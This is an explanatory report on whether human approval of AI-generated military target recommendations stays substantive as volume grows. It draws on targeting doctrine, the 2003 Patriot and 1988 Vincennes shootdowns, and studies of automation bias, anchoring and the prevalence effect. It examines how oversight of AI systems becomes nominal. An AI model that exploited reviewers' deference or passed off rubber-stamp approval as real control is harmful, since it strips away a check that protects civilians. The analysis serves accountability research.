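# Human review of AI target recommendations: is approval substantive when volume grows?

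## What does it mean for a person to approve a machine's target?

Targeting is the military work of choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it and checking the result. Armed forces now give part of that work to decision-support systems, which gather and rank information and recommend a course of action but leave the formal decision to a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says their possible military uses include advising on whom or what to attack, whom to detain and for how long, and which strategy to follow. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Developers now train the software on large amounts of data instead, and it extracts patterns that nobody wrote down.

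Governments that use this software for targeting generally say that a person approves each attack. The question is whether that approval is a real check or a formality, and high volume makes it pressing. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, swore in a declaration that US forces used AI to strike 2,000 distinct targets in Iran within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. That is about one target every three minutes, though this is not the time anyone spent on each target, since many people work in parallel and a target may sit on file for years. Still, witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. A related question is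 whether reviewers defer to the machine, as operators did in air-defence accidents, when recommendations arrive by the hundred with little time for each.

### The life of one target

Suppose an analyst suspects that the enemy stores rockets in a warehouse. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), a manual of targeting doctrine, describes the steps that lead to a strike under US rules. Before anyone looks at the warehouse, the commander issues guidance that sets the campaign's objectives, the priorities, the criteria for identifying a target, and who besides the commander may approve one.

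During collection, satellites, drones and intercepted calls produce far more data than analysts can read, and software now does much of the sorting. Wood and colleagues describe models that pick out tanks, aircraft and soldiers in live sensor feeds, and others that work through phone calls, radio broadcasts and social media posts. No one approves the warehouse as a target at this stage because no one has proposed attacking it.

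That proposal is called a target nomination, and either a person or a machine can make it. In the US process, staff then open an electronic folder to hold the intelligence, planning material and legal information on the warehouse. Once the folder meets the command's quality standards, the warehouse goes on a list of candidate targets.

Target vetting may come next. It is a check of the intelligence behind a nomination, separate from the decision to strike. The Joint Chiefs make vetting optional, so a target can reach approval in full compliance with doctrine without any outside agency having examined the evidence for it. They advise against requiring vetting for every target because that would strain the intelligence agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases. The commander asks for it when the staff could easily have mistaken what a place is, or when civilians may also use the place.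 The agencies' answer does not bind the commander. Faster vetting was also possible before the present software existed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) includes a time limit for "expedited" requests.

During validation, a board confirms that the warehouse fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, then adds it to a list of approved targets, often called a target bank. Hospitals, schools and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list, which staff must keep current.

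Specialists then match a weapon to the building and estimate the harm to civilians. Software can do the calculation, but the Joint Chiefs rule out basing the decision on a casualty figure alone. If the expected harm exceeds a set limit, the case goes to the defence secretary or the president. The nominations then go into one prioritised list for a given period, which the commander approves, so one signature covers many targets. Crews plan and fly the missions, and analysts assess the damage and sometimes discover a mistake.

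For fleeting targets, such as a truck carrying a rocket launcher, the Joint Chiefs allow a shorter process called dynamic targeting. Staff may know less about the target before the strike, but the legal requirements are the same. The Pentagon approved a new version of the doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), citing Bloomberg's account of internal documents, reports that under the new text AI would start some steps itself under human supervision, whereas until now a person has started each one.

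### How software arrives at a recommendation

A recommender begins with features, which are measurable facts about each candidate. Wood and colleagues list those that reporters have attributed to Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people: phone call patterns, messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of address. None of these is a hostile act, and a family that has fled its home also changes address often.

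In a typical design, developers train a model, *f*, on people whose status the military believes it knows, and the model gives weight to whatever features those people share. The model then converts any person's features, *x*, into a score, *s* = *f*(*x*). The software nominates everyone whose score is at or above a threshold, *t*. Sorting the names by score gives a ranked list.

Someone has to choose the threshold *t*, which determines how many nominations reviewers will face. Suppose a system scores 100,000 people between 0 and 1. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 might increase the number of nominations from 500 to 2,000. The extra 1,500 people are nominated because an officer changed a setting, not because anyone learned something new about them. They also resemble the known cases less closely, so list accuracy, the share of nominations that are correct, will usually fall. A score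 of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being a fighter only if someone has checked that nine in ten people with that score turned out to be fighters.

How much of this information reaches the reviewer depends on the system's design, and most designs are secret. A reviewer will typically see a name or a location, perhaps an image, a rank and a short summary. The screen is much less likely to show the weights behind the score, the quality of the training examples or the system's error rate in that district. GZERO Media (2026) reports an account from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the US system Maven, of an army artillery targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little view of why the software had flagged each item. This is a second-hand account of one soldier's experience, and it does not establish how most reviewers work.

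Some products do offer explanations. Palantir, the American company behind Maven, advertises that users of its MetaConstellation platform can ask it questions in plain English. But software that explains its own recommendation draws on the same data, so its answer cannot expose a fault in that data. This is presumably why members of both US parties proposed a bill in July 2026. It would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

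### What the reviewer is asked to judge

The word "approve" covers three different tasks. The first is identification, which means confirming that a warehouse, for example, really is a rocket store. The second is legal judgement, which means deciding whether the law permits an attack on it, given what it is and how many civilians the strike would probably harm. The third is deciding whether to attack at all, even if the law allows it. The Joint Chiefs give the example of mobile phone towers that the enemy uses, which can be valid targets, but destroying them may also cut off the attacker's own phones. An attacker can also lose a source of intelligence or use up a scarce weapon on a minor target.

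Identifying a target and judging whether a strike on it would be lawful require different knowledge, and different people often do the two tasks. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) cites Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl's argument that software can inform the legal decision but should never replace human judgement in it. That argument does not address errors in identification. A lawyer who reads "rocket store" in the file and carefully weighs the expected harm will still approve an unlawful strike if the building is a bakery. Careful legal work does not correct a wrong label unless someone goes back to the evidence for it.

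Official standards do not specify how much checking is enough. The American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. The vagueness is partly deliberate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations that the right level of judgement varies with the circumstances. That is a fair point about war, but it leaves outsiders with no way to tell when a review has fallen short.

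A more testable definition depends on whether the reviewer can detect false nominations, meaning those that name someone or something that is not a lawful military target. Review is substantive if the person approving nominations can detect false ones and does reject them, and nominal if that person lacks the time, information or authority to detect them. A coalition letter to Congress, published by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a similar standard, a human operator with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

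On this definition, whether a review is substantive does not depend on the seniority or number of people who sign. The rejection rate alone does not settle the question either, since a reviewer with a very accurate list will have little to reject. A review can also be substantive for some errors and nominal for others. Someone with a recent drone image can tell whether a building still stands at the given coordinates, but may be unable to tell whether the man who sleeps there is a fighter or his cousin.

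A reviewer who has the time, the information and the authority, but still approves a false nomination, falls between the two definitions. A common explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, divide it into two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt, for instance by approving the bakery because the software flagged it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no prompt came, for instance by not checking the building next door because the software gave no warning that families had moved in. Discussions of targeting focus on wrong prompts, but missing warnings may be harder to catch because there is nothing on the screen to disagree with.

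People can also err the other way and reject good advice because a machine gave it, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues measured both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's, which is some evidence that training helps. It is weaker evidence about review at high volume, because the cadets were volunteers answering a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software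 whose accuracy varied, so improving the machine can make the person less watchful.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Decision-support systems are different from autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon defines as weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The ICRC makes the same distinction. Software may feed information to a weapon, but the combination is not an autonomous weapon as long as a human decides. Air-defence systems can count as autonomous weapons, but they generally run on simple fixed rules rather than machine learning, which matters when comparing them with systems that recommend targets.

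People often describe the human role as being "in the loop", a phrase that generally conveys some degree of direct human involvement (DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*); "on the loop" means oversight. Both phrases describe the person's position but not what that person could notice. If review is nominal, a decision-support system chooses the targets in practice, even though it is defined as only an adviser. Some American lawmakers want to bring decision-support systems and autonomous weapons under common rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that the House Armed Services Committee's June 2026 version of the annual defence bill would have directed the Pentagon to extend its autonomous-weapons directive to mission planning.

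### Why the evidence is hard to get

Militaries keep the design and performance of these systems secret. Wood and colleagues concede that writing about some of them takes "educated guesswork", and that most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Such accounts can conflict. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting, think early reports that reviewers had only seconds per target were probably wrong.

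Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that Congress lacks the detail to know whether a person is always involved in approving strikes: "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it." Common Dreams reported that Democratic lawmakers wrote to the head of the Pentagon after a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 175 people. They asked whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it.

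Official denials often don't address whether human review is substantive. According to Amoussou, a US defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. That can be true even if every review is nominal. Anonymous reviewers can describe what happened at their own desks but seldom across a whole campaign, and readers cannot judge their motives. Officials can consult the wider record but have reasons to present it favourably. Testing both accounts requires the record itself, above all how many nominations reviewers rejected and how long they spent on each.

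## What did air-defence accidents show about deferring to machines?

Investigators have been able to reconstruct much of how operators made their decisions in a few air-defence accidents. After a crew shoots down an allied aircraft or an airliner, they recover the data, question the operators and estimate how long each decision took. Writers on automation often cite the two allied aircraft that American Patriot batteries destroyed in 2003 as proof that people defer to machines. The evidence for this is fairly good, though the crews also had little other information. Writers often also cite the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, but that was a different kind of error.

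### The Tornado, March 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that uses a radar, a control station and missile launchers to destroy aircraft and incoming missiles. Its software classifies each object the radar tracks. The crew sees icons for friend, foe or unknown moving across a digital map, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

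Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot and navigator died instantly. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when they saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, but received no answer. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

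The software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were very broad. Engineers had based the criteria on such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft's IFF equipment also had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. The battery also lacked one set of the IFF codes that coalition aircraft were using. The British board of inquiry thought that a crew with a wider view of the airspace would probably have recognised the Tornado as friendly. Waiting might also have prevented the attack, since the Tornado's path was about to change and the software would probably have reclassified it.

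It is not clear that this was automation bias. The board does not describe any information available to the crew that contradicted the label. Their only check, the IFF query, was not independent of the label, because a missing IFF response was among the features the software used to classify an object as a hostile missile. With so little time and information, even a sceptical crew could have given only nominal review. The main evidence for bias is their training. The board found that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that a separate US investigation found the crew had followed the rules and procedures, so they acted roughly as the Army had prepared them to.

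### The F/A-18, April 2003

Eleven days after the Tornado was lost, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two accounts of how this happened.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) gives US Central Command's official summary of the accident. A battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake. The reports reinforced each other, and operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

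Hawley, who later studied the accidents for the Army, says the launch that brought down the F/A-18 was accidental. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a "second look" before anything fired, so batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. A false ballistic missile track appeared, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes there was no Iraqi missile and that the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

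The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. Central Command had the investigators' evidence, but its summary did not explain how operators confused a plane with a much faster missile. Hawley spoke with members of the Army's investigating team, but he was writing 14 years later and had been warning against automatic mode since 1992. In both accounts, people treated a false missile track as real. If Hawley is right, the human check that the Army added after the first accident also failed, because the person in charge of it did not realise that his order amounted to approval.

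### How rare were the errors?

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot wrongly shot down two aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. That rate makes the system seem very reliable.

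The same two errors are a much larger share of the times Patriot fired. By Hawley's count, two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The two rates differ because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny chance of mislabelling each flight produced a large share of false alarms among the few tracks that led to a launch. A crew's everyday experience of a system that is almost always right is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust it when a hostile symbol appears.

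The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures, its displays and its training of operators to trust the system suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator involvement and control. It also noted that IFF had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley adds that operational tests before the war had produced some of the same kinds of incident. The institution had therefore seen these errors before, even though they were rare for any one crew.

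### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from an airfield that both civilian and military aircraft used.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the data Aegis collected were accurate and that the airliner was climbing. But 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a crew member reported that it was losing altitude, as an attacking aircraft might, and three others supported him. The investigators never satisfactorily explained the misreading. The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter also came from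 the crew, not the software. An operator had picked up a military transponder signal, most likely from a plane still on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. If the crew had deferred to the altitude on its displays, it would have had one less reason to shoot.

Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion because, they write, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The investigation's record does not support the claim that Aegis identified the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the findings that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The crew got the altitude wrong, but they did not reject a machine identification of the aircraft as an airliner, because there was none.

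Even the misreading may have had a partly technical cause. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the US Navy's historical office, reports that the captain asked about the contact by its track number, 4474. By then the computer had given the airliner a different number and assigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. The answer, "descending", described the jet. If this account is right, the crew lost track of which aircraft the output referred to, rather than trusting Aegis too much or too little. A reviewer who opens the wrong file could make the same mistake.

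Cox also describes a possible case of deference aboard another ship, the frigate USS Sides. Its captain watched the contact climb, noticed that it emitted none of a fighter's electronic signals, and concluded that it was an airliner. He did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that the more advanced radar on the Vincennes gave its crew a better picture.

The causes of the shootdown remain in dispute. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, a study of the incident, points to the multiple interpretations in later reports, hearings and studies. Crowe doubted that the altitude report was decisive, since the captain had less than five minutes and the aircraft was closing on him without answering his warnings. But Crowe was defending the Navy's conduct, and he later admitted that he had wrongly told the press that the ship was in international waters. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report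 on air-defence automation, argues that blaming "human error" spares the automated features from scrutiny.

Recent accidents can be just as hard to classify. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy jets, hitting one. The Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the Navy's finding that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. That finding could describe a crew that trusted a wrong label or ignored a correct one.

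### When crews deferred

The two Patriot accidents suggest five conditions that make deference likely:

- The crew had very little time. In the Tornado case it was about a minute, which is long by the standards of air defence: *Meaning-less Human Control* gives about six seconds, from detection to engagement, for several short-range systems in automatic mode.
- The software's guess reached the crew as a symbol for a missile, which looks like a fact.
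- The crew had no independent second source. The Tornado crew's IFF query repeated something the software had already taken into account. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18, the batteries and the command centre took each other's mistakes as confirmation.
- Training rewarded trust. According to Hawley, the Army's own inquiry criticised an emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking.
- Errors were rare in any one crew's experience. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

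These conditions occurred together in the two accidents, so we cannot tell which mattered most. Nobody knows how often crews doubted a false label and held their fire, because those cases would not have prompted a board of inquiry.

### How deliberate targeting differs

The table compares a Patriot crew with a person who reviews software's recommendations for deliberate targeting, which means planned strikes on targets that staff have had time to study.

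| | Patriot crew, 2003 | Reviewer of a planned target |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the time limit? | The approaching object, by its speed | Mostly the commander, who can allow days or demand an answer at once |
| Is the reviewer under threat? | Yes, if the label is correct | Usually not |
| How many decisions per shift? | Usually none: nine real missiles in 30 days, among about 60 batteries | Possibly a great many, though militaries seldom publish the number |
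| Does an error become visible? | Yes, and soon: an allied aircraft is missing | Often only if someone investigates who died |
| What else can the reviewer consult? | An IFF query and a poor radio link | Potentially drone images, intercepted calls, other analysts and the no-strike list |

People who review target nominations usually have more time than Patriot crews did and face less danger, which should weaken deference. A Patriot crew that doubted a correct label might have been killed within a minute, whereas a reviewer who doubts a correct nomination usually loses a chance to strike, and a fixed target such as a warehouse can be struck later. Waiting also lets new evidence arrive, which is why the British board thought a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. But a commander who wants more strikes can restore the time pressure by ordering short deadlines. Kahn and colleagues list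 the need for faster decisions among the reasons officers might hand too much to software.

Access to other evidence should also make reviewers defer less, provided the evidence is independent of what the software used. Suppose software nominates a man partly because of his phone records. A reviewer who opens those records and finds the suspicious calls has learned no more than the Patriot crew did from the unanswered IFF query. A recent photograph showing who lives in the house would be a better check, if the software had not already used it.

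Errors in target recommendations are harder to see than errors in air defence, which should make reviewers defer more, and this may be the most important difference between the two. A missing allied aircraft forces an investigation. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders changed the firing procedure within days, and after the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. A strike that kills a man whom software wrongly identified as a fighter need not prompt any such response. If the file still lists him as a fighter after his death, the mistake is counted as a success, and the reviewer has one more reason to trust the next recommendation. The label "fighter" is also harder to disprove than "missile", because people can keep disagreeing about what a dead man did.

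Making more decisions could help or hurt a reviewer's judgment. Patriot crews had trouble staying alert because almost nothing happened, while a reviewer with a long queue has too much to do, which may also wear down attention. Frequent decisions could make reviewers better at spotting errors, but only if someone tells them which of their approvals were wrong.

After 2003 the Army added incidents like the Iraq shootdowns to its courses and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not go as planned. A targeting staff could teach reviewers to question AI recommendations in the same way, but it would need a collection of known mistakes to teach from.

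## Why would more recommendations make each review weaker?

More recommendations leave less time for each review unless the number of reviewers grows as fast. People also check less when a tool is usually right, miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and lean towards an answer they have already seen. The evidence for these effects comes mostly from medicine, laboratories and online surveys, because militaries have published almost nothing about how their reviewers perform.

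### The time budget

Suppose 12 analysts each spend eight hours a day reviewing target nominations. Together they have 12 × 8 × 60 = 5,760 minutes a day, so if *N* nominations arrive in a day, each nomination gets an average of 5,760/*N* minutes. The last column of the table assumes, again for illustration, that a proper check takes 20 minutes.

| Nominations per day | Average time for each, with 12 analysts | Analysts needed for 20 minutes each |
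|---|---|---|
| 50 | 115 minutes | 3 |
| 1,000 | under 6 minutes | 42 |
| 10,000 | about 35 seconds | 417 |

If each nomination takes 20 minutes to check, the 12 analysts can check 288 a day. Beyond that, they have to skip some or spend less time on each. They could clear the obvious cases quickly and save time for the hard ones, but a false nomination that looks typical would then get the least attention. Lowering a system's threshold lengthens the list, and if the list quadruples, the time available for each nomination falls to a quarter.

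Average review time alone does not show whether review is substantive. Software that gathers the images and call records into one file might cut a 20-minute check to five minutes, and the same 12 analysts could then handle 1,152 nominations. But they would depend on how the software selects what goes in the file.

The number of errors a reviewer catches can depend closely on the number of checks it makes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a language model that reviewed drafts about companies' accounts and could look up individual lines in the original statements. It caught none of the faulty drafts with no look-ups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. In a related test, it corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so it missed errors because it had not checked the relevant lines. People can also miss an error in a line they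 have checked.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. These were design workshops, so they do not show which approach catches the most errors.

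Time pressure can also make people rely more on the software. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images they had a 10-second countdown. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7 per cent of cases, with or without the countdown, but the countdown raised the average error in those cases from 19 to 28 percentage points. Average reliance on the AI also rose under the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it).

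That effect is modest, and earlier research was mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study that found more reliance on automation under time pressure and another that found less. They also note that the pressure in real clinics comes from the number of cases, not a countdown. A test with twenty images is therefore a poor approximation of working through a queue of hundreds.

### Tools that are usually right

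Checking less can be a reasonable response to a reliable tool. The instructions to the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* put the time for a look-up at three minutes and the time lost to a missed error at ten hours, or 600 minutes. Checking every line of a draft took nine look-ups, or 27 minutes, so it was worth doing only if more than 27/600 = 4.5 per cent of drafts contained an error. The reviewer checked more when the experimenters told it that errors were more common.

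People who review targets face a similar trade-off. When the queue is long, time spent checking one nomination leaves less for the others. A missed error mainly harms the people in the building, and the reviewer may never hear about it. A reviewer who has checked 200 nominations and found nothing wrong therefore sees little reason to check the next one thoroughly. This may partly explain Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software.

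Even people who are trying hard miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, where someone looks for a particular item in an image. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making an item rarer can raise the share that people miss from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. In target review, the rare item is the false nomination, and approving is the equivalent of answering "nothing here".

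This could happen in two ways. People might become worse at telling the two kinds of image apart (lower sensitivity), or they might demand more evidence before they report the rare item (a stricter criterion). Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable change in sensitivity but a large shift in the criterion, about 1.8 standard deviations. Small studies reported larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated this average. If the shift carries over to targeting, a reviewer who has approved hundreds of nominations in a row could still recognise a bad one but would need stronger evidence to reject it.

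Expertise did not significantly reduce the effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, a study of breast screening, found that when 1 per cent of cases had cancer, clinicians missed cancers that they detected when half the cases did. When they missed the cancers, the clinicians believed they were doing their real work, so a lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the misses.

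Boredom may explain much of the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 times each for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in half the displays for some people and in 10 per cent for others. The 10 per cent condition is like looking for false nominations on a list with 90 per cent accuracy. After a quarter of the searches, a prompt asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. If mind wandering is the main cause, shorter shifts and more varied work might help reviewers, but rest alone would not be enough if people instead demand more evidence when errors are rare.

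More time may not be enough either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts to reduce the effect. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. The only thing that helped was inserting short bursts in which the rare item appeared often and people learned whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms. Seeded tests use a similar idea.

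Feedback can make the problem worse when errors are rare. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after every search whether they had been right, probably because nearly every message confirmed that nothing was there. Telling reviewers about every correct approval could therefore teach them to expect no errors, so it would be better to show them a good number of mistakes. Most target reviewers presumably get no such feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect for them. But Dewis and colleagues still found the effect without giving feedback.

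Fewer errors can get through despite weaker review if the software is more accurate. Suppose reviewers miss 10 per cent of false nominations when half of a list is false, and 40 per cent when only 1 per cent is. From 1,000 nominations, they would catch 450 false ones and approve 50 in the first case, and catch six and approve four in the second. But the software may get worse without anyone noticing, for example because families have moved into buildings that fighters used to occupy. If list accuracy fell from 99 to 90 per cent and reviewers still missed 40 per cent of errors, they would approve 40 false nominations.

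### What a confidence score tells a reviewer

Suppose the screen shows a score of 0.87 beside a man's name. If nobody has checked the scores against what turned out to be true, the reviewer knows only that the software ranked this man above someone with 0.80. The reviewer may be able to use that ranking to decide whom to check first, but not to estimate how many people on the list are civilians.

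A calibrated probability, meaning a score tested against outcomes, is more useful. A commander with 1,000 nominations at 0.87 should expect about 130 false ones, which might be a reason to raise the threshold or add staff, but the commander still would not know which people were wrongly nominated. A probability that was right on average last year may also be wrong in a new district, or after people change how they use their phones.

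A reviewer needs the underlying evidence to find a particular mistake. The call records might show that the phone has a new user, or a photograph might show children living in the house. Examining this evidence takes minutes, so access to it makes little practical difference when the reviewer has 35 seconds per nomination.

Developers often propose a shortcut in which the software briefly explains its conclusion. Experiments suggest this is a weak safeguard. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The explanations improved accuracy no more than showing the answer and a confidence level. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment also saw explanations, including the cells the AI had detected, and still sometimes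 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

People seem to do better when the software prompts them to check for themselves. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs promote independent verification. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives an example using 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two leading answers helped people when the AI was right but brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answer. A targeting staff could do something similar by asking an analyst "who uses this building?" before revealing that the software has labelled it a command post.

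Warning reviewers that the software can make mistakes may also help. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports a benefit from giving this warning to people who read scans. The warning is easy to add, but it may lose its effect if it appears on every screen.

### Anchoring on the machine's answer

Anchoring is the tendency of a first piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. The pathologists' final estimates were roughly 0.55 times their earlier estimates plus 0.44 times the AI's. The weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it.

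Giving weight to advice is often sensible, and the AI reduced the pathologists' average error, but it also pulled them towards wrong estimates. In 67 cases its advice moved a pathologist across the 25 per cent line that the researchers used to separate right answers from wrong ones, correcting 29 mistakes and creating 38. Approving a target is a yes-or-no decision, and such decisions can get worse even when the average error falls.

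One remedy is to have reviewers examine the evidence before they see the machine's answer. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers if they searched a scan themselves before seeing the software's marks, with no increase in false alarms. Targeting staff can only partly copy this, because even if they hide the score and the label, the reviewer will usually know that the software flagged the file. Searching first also takes time, which reviewers lack when the queue is long.

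*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) reports two virtual-reality experiments that put people under much greater pressure. Participants watched the ground from a simulated drone and had about two and a half seconds to say whether each object was a target, while an AI marked it red or blue. When the AI was wrong, the 17 participants were right 50.2 per cent of the time if its mark came at once and 61.1 per cent if it came after a delay. The faster AI was also less accurate, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

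These experiments also suggest that adding reviewers may not help if they all see the same mark. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), an earlier experiment by the same team, wrong marks cut the average participant's accuracy to 43.5 per cent. A simulated majority vote among eight participants was right only 42.6 per cent of the time, because most people had made the same mistake. In the 2026 experiment, simulated groups of eight reached 74 per cent when the wrong mark came at once but 100 per cent when it came late. Approval of a nomination by eight reviewers is therefore much more reliable if they have formed their own views first.

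### The West Point experiment and the nine-country study

The most direct evidence on military judgement comes from two surveys that used the same task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave it to about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues gave it to their 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey, all of whom had attended university and were no older than 25.

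Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and only 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, they received advice after they answered and could switch their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. It came from an algorithm or an analyst, which the survey described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

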